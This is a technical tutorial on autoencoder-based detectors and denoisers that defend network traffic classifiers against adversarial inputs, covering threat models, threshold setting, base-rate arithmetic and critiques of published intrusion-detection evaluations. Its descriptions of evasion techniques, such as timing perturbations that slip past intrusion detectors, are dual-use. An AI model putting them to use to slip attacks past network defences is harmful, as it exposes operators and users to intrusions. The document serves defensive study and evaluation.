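# Autoencoder detector-and-denoiser defences for network traffic classifiers, and how to test them

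## Traffic classifiers, adversarial inputs and autoencoders

A network traffic classifier is a program that assigns a label to data crossing a network. Some classifiers identify the application that produced the data, such as a video service or a voice call. Others identify the kind of device that sent it, or separate intrusions from ordinary use. Network operators use the labels to give calls priority over downloads, plan capacity, trace faults and catch attacks. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) point out in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* that operators seldom control all the phones, laptops and sensors on their networks, so they have to work out the label from the passing data.

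Network traffic could once be matched to an application by its port number, but this became unreliable as many applications came to share the web ports. Operators later searched packet contents for known patterns, which encryption has largely made impossible. Much current work therefore trains machine-learning models on the sizes, directions and timing of packets, which remain visible under encryption.

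Traffic classifiers share a weakness with image classifiers: a small, deliberate change to the input can make them choose the wrong label. One defence puts two neural networks called autoencoders in front of the classifier. The first, the detector, flags suspicious inputs. The second, the denoiser, tries to undo the alteration in inputs the detector lets through. Good test results for such a defence need careful reading. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, describes a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

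### Who gains from fooling a classifier

The most obvious adversary of a traffic classifier is an intruder who wants an attack labelled as ordinary use. In *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security*, Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2019) argue that security applications face more of this threat than other fields do, because they already have opponents who constantly probe them for inputs that get through. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* covers attacks on intrusion detection, malware detection and device identification systems in networks of household and industrial devices. Fooling a device identification system could let an attacker pass off an unauthorised device as an approved one.

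The person fooling the classifier may also be doing nothing harmful. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) aims to help people whose government blocks certain applications. It pads and delays packets so that the classifier mistakes a blocked application for a specific allowed one. On one dataset, its average success rate was 82.0% when it could choose the changes to a connection's opening packets all at once, but 33.2% when it had to finalise each packet before the next one appeared.

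*Clean* and *adversarial* describe whether someone has altered an input to fool the classifier, while *benign* and *malicious* describe whether the traffic itself does harm. An undisguised port scan, in which one machine tries many ports on another in search of an open service, is clean and malicious. If someone reading the news pads their connection to get past a censor, that traffic is adversarial and benign. Work on images often uses "benign" for any unaltered picture, as *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) does, but this usage can cause confusion in intrusion detection, where unaltered traffic may be malicious.

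### Packet bytes, flow statistics and packet time series

Traffic classifiers usually classify flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. In practice, a metering device groups packets that arrive within a time window and share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Most recent systems merge the two directions into one record but keep separate counts for each. The classifier then takes its input in one of three forms.

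*Flow statistics* reduce a flow to a fixed list of numbers, called features. Pekár and colleagues sort these into packet sizes, timing, volume and protocol details. *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy, 2021) used only five features to tell apart browsing, chat, streaming, mail, voice calls, file sharing and file transfer, each with and without a virtual private network. These were the flow's duration and the mean and longest gap between packets in each direction. Such timings also vary for harmless reasons, such as congestion, so a defence that treats every unusual gap as an attack will raise many false alarms.

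A *packet time series* keeps the order of the packets and records a few values for each. Systems differ in how much they retain. *One task to rule them all* (2025) compares three systems. The first uses only the direction of each packet in a sequence of 5,000, and the second uses the direction, size and time gap of 32 packets. The third turns packet sizes and arrival times into a greyscale image.

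*Packet bytes* are the raw contents of packets, with or without headers. Designers must choose which bytes to keep, and *SoK* (2025) lists three options: the first bytes of the whole flow, of a run of packets taken together, or of each packet in the run. The last option preserves the boundaries between packets. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) combines three forms of input in a single model: flow statistics, seven values per packet, and a byte window from each of the first five packets.

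Statistics take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they depend on which features someone chose. Bytes carry more information, along with more quirks of the particular dataset. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, showed how much these quirks can matter even without an attack. They trained a byte-based model called YaTC to recognise websites from encrypted traffic and measured an accuracy of 1.0000. Accuracy fell to 0.3582 when they tested it on visits to the same websites with a newer, quantum-resistant key exchange, which makes the opening messages longer. Clean traffic can therefore be unlike the training data, which is a problem for any detector that works by flagging unfamiliar inputs.

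Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020), in *Adversarial Network Traffic*, showed that deliberate attacks can also badly degrade classifiers for all three forms of input: single packets, the bytes in a flow's first packets, and time series.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A list of numbers, x, describes a flow, and y is the flow's true label. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ = x + d that still belongs to class y but that the classifier labels differently. The added part, d, is the perturbation. An adversary making an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while one making a targeted attack wants a particular label, as the censored user does.

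Without a limit on d the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the flow with a different one altogether. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and require the size of d to stay within it. Two measures of size are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²).

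For d = (0.03, −0.04, 0) the L-infinity norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05. The gap between the two norms can grow with the number of features. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every feature by 0.1 at once, which is an L2 distance of about 0.17 with three features and about 0.89 with eighty. A stated ε therefore means little without the norm, the number of features and their scale. Image papers often give ε in brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas traffic features are usually rescaled first.

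The budget has a natural justification for images because a person will probably see the same picture if d is small. People don't inspect flow records that way, so a traffic attack should be judged by whether the altered packets still do their job and how many extra bytes and how much delay it adds. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, an attacker can safely lengthen or delay a packet but cannot shrink it or send it before it exists, whereas a norm treats increases and decreases alike. The size of ε alone therefore does not show whether an attack is realistic, or even possible.

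### What the attacker knows

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each feature. A black-box attack uses only the outputs. Among the standard test attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool need gradients, while the boundary attack needs only the predicted label. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can also train a surrogate model on similar data, run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This often works because adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool others.

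Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence, independently of what they know about the classifier. An *oblivious* attacker targets the classifier without taking account of the detector or denoiser. An *adaptive* attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the whole system. An attacker can know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a detector is in front of it. Many published tests assume such an attacker, and calling these tests "white-box" makes them sound more severe than they are.

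Papers have no standard terms for how much an attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses three levels of knowledge. *RAID* (2020), which presents a detector for adversarial inputs, uses two. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* also uses two, and reuses the words "black-box" and "white-box" for the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

| Attacker | Carlini and Wagner | *RAID* | *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* |
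|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Zero-knowledge | Static | Black-box |
| Adaptive, without the detector's parameters | Limited-knowledge | – | – |
| Adaptive, with the detector's parameters | Perfect-knowledge | Adaptive | White-box |

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* uses "adaptive" in yet another sense, to describe an attacker who refines an input by observing the model's outputs, whether or not a defence is present.

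Whether a defence appears to work can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner retested a detector for images of handwritten digits and found that it caught adversarial examples with 98% accuracy when the attacker did not know about the detector. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, with changes to the images only slightly larger than those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

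### From detector to denoiser to classifier

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original. The reconstruction error is the distance between the two, often measured as the L2 norm of their difference. Because the shorter list cannot hold everything, the network has to rely on regularities in its training data, and it tends to rebuild inputs badly when they lack those regularities.

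A defender can use that tendency to build a detector by training the autoencoder on clean traffic, picking a threshold, and flagging any input whose reconstruction error exceeds it. *Development of an Adapter for Analyzing and Protecting Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a detector of this kind for a traffic classifier. It uses a six-layer autoencoder whose training data contained no attacks on the classifier.

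Autoencoders can also serve as the intrusion detector itself. In that case, the autoencoder is trained on benign traffic, a large reconstruction error suggests malicious traffic, and an attacker tries to fool the autoencoder. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) covers this case and adds further detectors, either beside the intrusion detector or behind it. A detector meant to protect a separate intrusion classifier must instead learn from both benign and malicious traffic, without adversarial changes. If its training data leaves out port scans, it is likely to flag every port scan as adversarial, including those the classifier would have labelled correctly.

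The denoiser is an autoencoder trained to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted version. What it learns to remove depends on the corruption used in training. In *MalPhase* (2021), a malware classifier that works on flow data, the "noise" is harmless background traffic mixed in with the malware's own, and the training does not involve an adversary. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) puts a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier to weaken adversarial perturbations. *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) applies denoising autoencoders to intrusion detection and reports that, under attack, they raised the detection rate by 45% on packet data and 12% on flow data.

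The two-stage design, which comes from a 2017 defence for image classifiers called MagNet, handles an input in this order:

1. The detector computes its score. If the score passes the threshold, the system flags the input as adversarial and stops.
2. Otherwise the denoiser replaces the input with a rebuilt version.
3. The classifier labels the rebuilt version.

An adversarial input evades the defence only if it stays under the detector's threshold and the classifier still mislabels it after the denoiser has rebuilt it. The defence can also cause errors when there is no attack, if the detector flags a clean flow or the denoiser changes one so that the classifier mislabels it.

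### A classifier with three features

A toy system makes these parts concrete. Each flow has three features, all between 0 and 1:

- x1 is the share of the flow's bytes sent to the user.
- x2 is the mean gap between packets, rescaled.
- x3 is the share of bytes sent by the user.

Every byte travels in one direction or the other, so x1 + x3 = 1 in all real traffic. Actual flow records contain similar constraints. For example, a sample record in Pekár and colleagues lists four packets forward, three back and seven in total, and the total must equal the sum of the other two.

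The toy classifier computes 3*x1 − 2*x2 + x3 − 1 and labels a flow "video" when the result is positive. For example, the flow (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), with 60% of its bytes going to the user, scores 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 and is labelled "video". In real traffic x3 = 1 − x1, so the score simplifies to 2*(x1 − x2), and a flow counts as video when its download share exceeds its scaled packet gap. However, the classifier uses the full formula for every input, including inputs that no real flow could produce.

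The toy autoencoder projects any input onto the plane x1 + x3 = 1, moving it to the nearest point where the two shares add up to 1. Its encoder keeps two numbers, a = (x1 − x3 + 1)/2 and b = x2, and its decoder returns (a, b, 1 − a). The flow (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) is already on the plane, so it comes back unchanged and its reconstruction error is 0. If a faulty meter reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), the shares add up to 1.2, so the autoencoder takes 0.1 off each and returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.6). The L2 reconstruction error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, and the classifier's score drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

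Unlike the toy version, a trained autoencoder learns an approximate and usually curved surface from examples, so it reconstructs even clean flows with some error, and the defender has to decide how much to tolerate. In both cases, the reconstruction error measures only distance from the surface. In the toy version, if x2 changes from 0.3 to 0.5 while the two shares stay the same, the error is still 0 and the denoised flow keeps the new value.

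## Training the detector and setting its threshold

A real detector's performance depends on its training flows, how the defender prepares them and where the defender sets the threshold.

### From flow records to a threshold

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect clean flows from the network that the detector will protect, and divide them into one set for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing.
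2. Scale each numeric feature, usually to the range 0 to 1, by computing (x − min)/(max − min). The minimum and maximum come from the training set alone.
3. Encode each categorical feature as a group of columns that hold 0 or 1. The protocol field, for instance, becomes three columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP, exactly one of which is 1.
4. Train the autoencoder on the first set.
5. Compute the detector's score for every flow in the second set.
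6. Choose an acceptable false positive rate, α, and set the threshold τ so that a share α of those scores lies above it.

Without scaling, a byte count in the millions would outweigh a packet gap of a few milliseconds in the reconstruction error. Encoding each category as its own column also changes how much each feature contributes. *MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, turns the 41 fields of each record in NSL-KDD, a widely used intrusion dataset, into 121 numeric features. If an autoencoder rebuilds a rare service as a common one, the two wrong columns alone produce an L2 error of √2, which is more than an error across the full range of one scaled numeric feature. A detector can therefore flag a flow just because it uses an unusual service.

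Setting the threshold requires a separate set of flows because an autoencoder rebuilds the flows it trained on better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training set would be too low. With 10,000 held-out flows and α = 5%, τ is the 9,500th score in ascending order, and 500 flows exceed it. The sampling error in that rate is about 0.2 percentage points. Much lower rates require far more data, because at α = 0.01% a single flow out of the 10,000 determines the threshold. The chosen rate holds only while new traffic resembles the held-out set. A software update that changes how connections open, like the new key exchange that Li and colleagues tested, could push many clean flows over the threshold at once.

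### Reconstruction error and the divergence between outputs

Write AE(x) for the autoencoder's rebuilt version of x. The simpler score is the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖₂

Some systems divide this by √n, where n is the number of features, to get the root mean square error. The division doesn't change the ranking of flows.

An attack can produce a small reconstruction error. In the toy system, the flow (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) scores −0.1, so the classifier does not label it "video". Adding 0.05 to both byte shares gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), which scores 0.1, so the classifier labels it "video". Its reconstruction error is 0.07, half that of the faulty meter reading in the earlier example. A defender who sets the threshold high enough to tolerate such readings also lets this attack through.

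The other common score comes from Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*. It compares what the classifier outputs for the input with what it outputs for the rebuilt version. Rebuilding a clean input should barely change the classifier's output, whereas rebuilding an adversarial one may remove the perturbation and change the output a great deal. The classifier produces a raw number z_i for each class i and converts these numbers to probabilities:

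p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here T is the temperature, which is normally 1. If p holds the probabilities for x, q those for AE(x), and m = (p + q)/2 is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i/m_i)

The divergence is 0 when the two outputs are identical and reaches ln 2 (about 0.69) when they put all their weight on different classes. Meng and Chen found it more sensitive to powerful attacks than reconstruction error.

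Temperature matters because classifiers are often so confident that large changes in the logits barely change the probabilities. Suppose a two-class model's logit for one class exceeds the other by 20 on the original input and by 8 on the rebuilt one. At T = 1, the probability of that class is above 0.999 for both inputs, and the divergence is about 0.0001. At T = 10, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.69, and the divergence rises to about 0.028. Clean flows also have higher divergences at T = 10, so the defender has to recompute the threshold for each temperature. If T is much higher, all outputs approach an even split, which hides the differences again.

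Neither score changes when a flow moves along the learned surface. Lengthening the packet gaps of the toy flow (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) until x2 = 0.65 lowers the classifier's score from 0.6 to −0.1 and changes the label, but the autoencoder returns the altered flow exactly, so the reconstruction error and the divergence are both 0. *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation* (Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues, 2025) says that current intrusion detection methods often falter in this way, when adversarial inputs mimic their training data.

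### Clean malicious traffic also looks unfamiliar

In an image task, every class the classifier knows is ordinary data, but an intrusion classifier has to recognise classes that are rare and unusual by nature. An autoencoder trained only on benign flows therefore also flags port scans that have not been modified to evade detection. This makes it an anomaly detector, and a further test is needed to show that it also detects adversarial inputs.

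That test needs clean malicious flows as a comparison group. If an experiment contains only benign flows and disguised attacks, a detector can score perfectly by flagging every attack, whether or not it is disguised. The most informative comparison is between each adversarial flow and the unaltered flow it came from. The experiment should also report false positive rates by class. If 2% of clean traffic is malicious, an overall rate of 5% could mean that the detector flags every malicious flow and only about 3% of the benign ones.

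Training on all classes removes this confusion, but the autoencoder may then miss disguised attacks. A disguised port scan usually remains close to ordinary port scans, because the attacker wants to change as little as possible and the scan still has to work. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild port scans may therefore rebuild the disguised one with low reconstruction error. Rare attack types also have few training examples, so the autoencoder may never learn them properly and may keep flagging them.

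Another option is to train a separate autoencoder for each class. *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks* (2023) trains a final network to combine two single-class autoencoders with an ordinary two-class network. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, an iterated version of FGSM fooled the two-class network in 99% of attempts and the combined system in none. The defence may explain this difference, but a success rate of zero can also mean that the attack was poorly suited to the combined system.

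A defender can also keep the benign-only autoencoder and run it only on flows that the classifier has labelled benign. By then the classifier has removed most clean attacks. Those it missed may still trigger the detector. This is useful for security, but it means that an alarm does not prove anyone tampered with the flow.

### MANDA: a second model of the classes

Wang and colleagues built MANDA around the tendency of adversarial flows to stay near their original class. Their clean traffic includes both benign and malicious flows, so the detector has to recognise the alteration itself. MANDA combines two scores, neither of which is reconstruction error.

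The manifold score compares the classifier with a second model, which assigns classes by how labelled and unlabelled flows cluster together. If p and q are the two models' probability lists, the score is ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖. The score is 0 when the lists match, and 1 + 1 − √2, or about 0.59, when one model is certain that a flow is malicious and the other is certain that it is benign. The decision-boundary score adds small random noise to the flow many times and measures how much the classifier's output varies, since an attacker who makes the smallest change that works usually ends up just across the boundary between two classes.

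Each score can serve as a detector alone, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of its values on clean flows. The full system feeds both scores into a logistic regression, a simple model that turns their weighted sum into one decision. Training it requires adversarial examples as well as clean flows, which makes the detector somewhat less general. Meng and Chen rejected training on adversarial examples because an earlier detector built that way had failed to generalise to other attacks and settings.

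The main experiment used NSL-KDD records of benign traffic and denial-of-service attacks, which are meant to overwhelm a service. Wang and colleagues left categorical features unchanged and limited changes in each other feature to 5% of its range. Under these limits, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.64% to 42.68%. Wang and colleagues then mixed the successful adversarial flows with an equal number of clean ones.

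The headline result is a detection rate of 98.41% at a 5% false positive rate, and the paper's introduction attributes it to MANDA under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The results table disagrees. It lists 95.93% for MANDA under that attack, and 98.41% for the manifold score alone under BIM. These are the table's detection rates at 5% false positives:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
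| Manifold score alone | 94.04% | 98.41% | 98.38% |
| Decision-boundary score alone | 17.27% | 27.91% | 71.00% |
| MANDA, both scores | 92.88% | 98.04% | 95.93% |
| Artifact, an earlier detector | 12.60% | 14.78% | 28.07% |

The manifold score accounts for nearly all of the detection at this threshold, and adding the other score slightly lowers the detection rate for all three attacks. The combination looks better on CICIDS2017, a newer dataset with several attack types. When set to catch 95% of adversarial flows there, MANDA, which combines the two scores, had a false positive rate of 2.5% to 7.0%, depending on the attack, compared with 3.8% to 9.4% for the manifold score alone.

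The attacker in these experiments knew everything about the classifier. In the 2021 conference paper, *MANDA*, the attacker had no knowledge of the detector. The later journal version allowed black-box access to the detector and added a test in which the attacker knew the defence. In that test, the attacker made adversarial flows that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, which moved them away from the decision boundary. The decision-boundary score performed worse, but MANDA's overall performance did not drop. However, this attack targets only the weaker of the two scores and does not try to make the second model agree with the classifier, so the test gives little evidence of how well MANDA detects traffic built to pass it.

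### Detectors trained on benign traffic

*NIDS-DA* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) places an autoencoder after the classifier. Lecture slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, *基于深度学习的NIDS对抗样本检测与防御技术* (袁, 2025), describe the method, which divides features into functional ones, which an attack needs to work, and non-functional ones, which an attacker can change freely. For a denial-of-service attack, timing and protocol are functional, while the number of failed logins is not. The autoencoder trains on the non-functional features of benign flows and checks only flows that the classifier has labelled benign.

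The test covered three datasets (NSL-KDD, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15) and five attacks, including FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. The detector caught every adversarial flow and raised fewer false alarms than a version trained on all features. Leaving out the functional features made clean flows easier to rebuild, so the threshold could be lower. On UNSW-NB15, it fell from 0.0157 to 0.0025.

The choice of threshold makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. According to 袁, the threshold is the mean reconstruction error of benign test flows. Using the mean does not hold the false positive rate at a chosen level. Half of all benign flows exceed it if the errors are symmetrically distributed, and fewer do if a few very large errors pull it up. Because the threshold comes from the test flows, there is also no untouched benign traffic left for measuring false alarms.

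The attacker in this study had the classifier's training data but not its parameters, and used a surrogate model to make adversarial flows. The attack stopped as soon as the surrogate labelled a flow benign, without testing the flow against the detector, so in practice the attacker was oblivious to the detector. D'Angelo, Ficco and Palmieri (2026) report the same perfect detection on UNSW-NB15 for another autoencoder defence, which attaches to an existing neural classifier without retraining it. They too derived their attacks from the classifier.

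Danesh, Sapireddy and Rahman (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting Adversarial Examples in IoT Networks*, detect adversarial inputs from the values in an autoencoder's hidden layers rather than from its output. They train the autoencoder, which is itself the intrusion detector, on normal traffic in the Kitsune data, which comes from a network of surveillance cameras. They then group the hidden-layer values for the normal inputs into two clusters and record the greatest distance from each cluster's centre. They count any later input that lies farther out as adversarial.

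This rule flags nothing in the training set, but a single unusual training input can raise the threshold. The false positive rate on new traffic is also unknown until measured. Danesh and colleagues report detecting almost 100% of inputs made with an iterative form of FGSM, but they discuss false positives only in general terms.

The attack was also easy to detect. It made benign traffic look malicious in order to flood the operator with false alarms. This requires raising the reconstruction error, which moves the input away from normal traffic and towards the region the detector flags. The experiment did not include the opposite case, where an intruder moves malicious traffic closer to normal traffic so that it passes as benign.

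In this first test, the attacker knew the autoencoder's parameters but ignored the detector. In the second test, the attacker knew about the detector and added noise to the values in the first hidden layer, and detection fell by almost 100%. This shows that the distance rule is fragile, but the attack requires write access to the running model. An attacker who can only send packets would have to find an input that produces similar values in that layer.

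### Scoring single flows or whole windows

A detector can score each flow separately or combine scores across a window of traffic. Combining helps when an attack shifts many scores slightly. Suppose clean scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, an attack adds 0.04 to each score, and scores are independent and follow a bell curve. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector that scores single flows catches about 26% of adversarial ones. A detector that averages 25 flows at a time catches over 99% of windows in which every flow is adversarial. But it catches only about 7% of windows in which one flow is adversarial, barely more than its false positive rate.

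The calculation also overstates the benefit of windows, because neighbouring flows are not independent in practice. Congestion can delay all of them together, and averaging does not remove a shift they share. The detector must also wait for a window to fill, and an alarm does not identify which flow caused it.

PANDA, an attack by Swain and colleagues, represents a window of 235 consecutive packets as a square greyscale image for model input, with one row of 235 bits per packet. The first 32 columns encode the time gap before each packet, and the others hold addresses, ports and lengths. The attacker trains an autoencoder on images of benign traffic as a surrogate for the intrusion detector, then applies a masked form of FGSM that can change only the 32 timing columns.

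Bunzel and Siwakoti propose two answers to PANDA in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, from July 2026. Their Residual Localisation Detector looks at where in the image the reconstruction error falls:

S = (error in the 32 timing columns) / (error in all 235 columns)

The detector flags a window when S is at least 0.160. This is only a little above 32/235, or about 0.136, the value S would have if the error were spread evenly across the image. On camera traffic, S averaged 0.037 for clean windows and 0.32 for adversarial ones. For ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another machine on the local network, the averages were much closer, at 0.12 and 0.19.

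Over 39,058 clean and 39,058 adversarial windows, the detector raised 2 false alarms and missed 111 attacks. It did much worse on one smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of disguised port scans and 24% of disguised service scans. These two cases are too small to affect the average, since with only 111 misses in total they can account for at most about 150 windows.

The second proposal, the Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency detector, uses a small autoencoder trained on the timing bits alone. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the autoencoder's errors on clean windows. The detector caught 1,323 of 1,342 adversarial windows and raised one false alarm.

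Bunzel and Siwakoti tested neither detector on traffic that was both real and effective at evading the intrusion detector. They tested the first on images in memory, which no network would carry in that form. They tested the second on adversarial images saved as packets. Saving them required rounding the times to whole microseconds and keeping them in order, which undid most of the perturbation and returned the intrusion detector's scores almost to their original values. The second detector's success may therefore depend on traces left by the alteration and conversion.

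The attacker did not know about either detector, and both detectors rely on the fact that PANDA changes only timing. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields might escape detection, and they leave attacks that target the detectors' scores to future work.

### What a false positive rate means in daily use

When adversarial flows are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, 100 of them adversarial, and the detector catches 70% of adversarial flows at a 5% false positive rate. It raises 70 true alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of the 999,900 clean flows), so only about one alarm in 715 is true. At one minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take about 834 hours.

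Even a 1% false positive rate produces thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) traces this point to Axelsson, who called it the base-rate fallacy. The problem is worse if the defence blocks flagged flows automatically, because tens of thousands of legitimate connections would fail.

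Lowering the false positive rate helps, as the same network shows if detection stays at 70%:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 41% |

Raising the threshold will usually reduce detection below 70%, however, because it also lets more adversarial flows through. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the earlier detector Artifact caught 97.66% of Carlini-Wagner inputs at a 15% false positive rate but only 28.07% at 5%.

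*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, alongside recall, the share of attacks caught, and discussing false positives in relation to the base rate. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. The Residual Localisation Detector's precision of 0.9999 comes from a test in which half the windows were adversarial. With the same error rates and 100 adversarial windows in a million, its precision would fall to about 0.66, or about 51 false alarms for every 100 true ones. MANDA, at its 5% setting, would catch about 96 of 100 adversarial flows and raise 49,995 false alarms, as many as the detector in the example.

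## Training the denoiser and joining the two stages

Researchers often call the denoiser's task adversarial purification. How well a denoiser does it depends mainly on what it learned to remove in training.

### The denoising loss

To train a denoiser, the defender takes a clean flow x, adds a corruption n, and adjusts the autoencoder until its output is close to the original flow. The usual loss is the average of this quantity over the training flows:

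‖AE(x + n) − x‖₂²

Setting n = 0 gives the loss of an ordinary autoencoder. The defender must choose the type and size of the corruption, how many flows to leave uncorrupted, and whether to compare the flows themselves or the classifier's responses to them.

Several clean flows could have produced the same corrupted one. The denoiser minimises its expected loss by outputting the average of these candidates, weighted by their probability. This average blurs the detail of individual flows, which is called over-smoothing. It also leans towards the most common kinds of traffic, so a denoiser can turn a malicious flow into something close to a benign one.

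Suppose a scaled feature equals 0.2 in benign flows, which make up 98% of the traffic, and 0.6 in port scans, which make up the other 2%. If the defender trains with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an ideal denoiser that receives 0.6 returns 0.59, which is still close to the value for a scan. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it returns 0.25, because an input of 0.6 is now more likely to come from a benign flow with a lot of noise than from a scan. The classifier then receives a nearly benign value for a scan that nobody has tampered with.

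Balancing the training set so that half its flows are scans raises that output to 0.55, but it also moves an untouched benign flow from 0.2 to 0.25. Training on benign flows alone is the worst choice here because the denoiser then has no examples of scans.

### Random noise or adversarial noise

Random noise requires no assumptions about the attack, but it is a poor imitation of one. If a classifier adds up 80 equally weighted features, an attacker who moves every feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 8. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same L2 norm, but it typically shifts the total by only 0.9 because its effects mostly cancel out.

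The alternative is to run an attack on the classifier and train the denoiser to turn each adversarial example back into its original. This gives the denoiser realistic examples of one attack but may leave it unprepared for others. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared both options on images. Its purifier uses a network that learns which direction to move an input, step by step, to turn a corrupted image into a clean one. Although this purifier is not an autoencoder, the comparison is useful because it involves the same choice of training noise.

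They trained one version on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM, one on Carlini-Wagner examples, and one on Gaussian noise. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Training noise | Clean images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 80.73% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
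| PGD examples | 80.75% | 52.90% | 66.67% |
| Carlini-Wagner examples | 80.84% | 28.67% | 75.51% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.75% | 59.57% | 60.65% |

Training on adversarial examples did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but the version trained on Carlini-Wagner examples performed poorly against PGD. The Gaussian version performed about equally well against both attacks, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 20 percentage points, partly because it also adds noise to every input at run time. When the attacker knew the purifier and used the strongest attack in the study, accuracy fell to 16% for the Gaussian version and below 1% for the other two.

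A similar dependence on the training attack appears in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, by Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal. They used MNIST images of handwritten digits, not network traffic. They trained a denoising autoencoder on 60,000 clean images and 60,000 FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25, then tested it with budgets from 0 to 0.5. In every test, the attacker was unaware of the denoiser.

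In what Sahay and colleagues call the semi-white-box setting, the attacker knew the classifier's architecture and training data. The denoiser raised average accuracy from 13.76% to 95.55%. In the black-box setting, the attacker computed the perturbations on a network with a different architecture, and the denoiser raised average accuracy from 18.54% to 78.37%. The black-box attack therefore did less damage than the semi-white-box attack to the undefended classifier, but more to the defended one. This is probably because the denoiser had trained on perturbations computed from the classifier's own architecture, so the other network's perturbations were less like its training data. Compressing the denoised image with a second autoencoder before classifying it raised the two averages slightly, to 96.27% and 79.88%.

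Newer work on intrusion detection often leaves this weakness untested. In *Image-Based Dual Defense Strategy for Adversarially Robust IDS in Smart Agriculture*, Saadouni, Gherbi and colleagues turn blocks of 138 traffic records into colour images. They combine a denoising autoencoder with adversarial training, which means training the classifier itself on adversarial examples. They report at least 96.50% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, but they used the same three methods (FGSM, an L2 version of it, and PGD) to make their training and test examples, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would handle a different kind of attack.

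### Noise size and the loss of detail

Training with large noise prepares the denoiser for large perturbations, but the denoiser also learns to discard more of each input. One remedy is to vary the noise. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, draw the standard deviation for each training image at random between 0 and a maximum. Collaert and colleagues do the same with the perturbation budget when they train on adversarial examples. Both methods include many nearly clean inputs, which helps the network learn to leave such inputs largely unchanged. Sahay and colleagues instead make exactly half of the training inputs clean.

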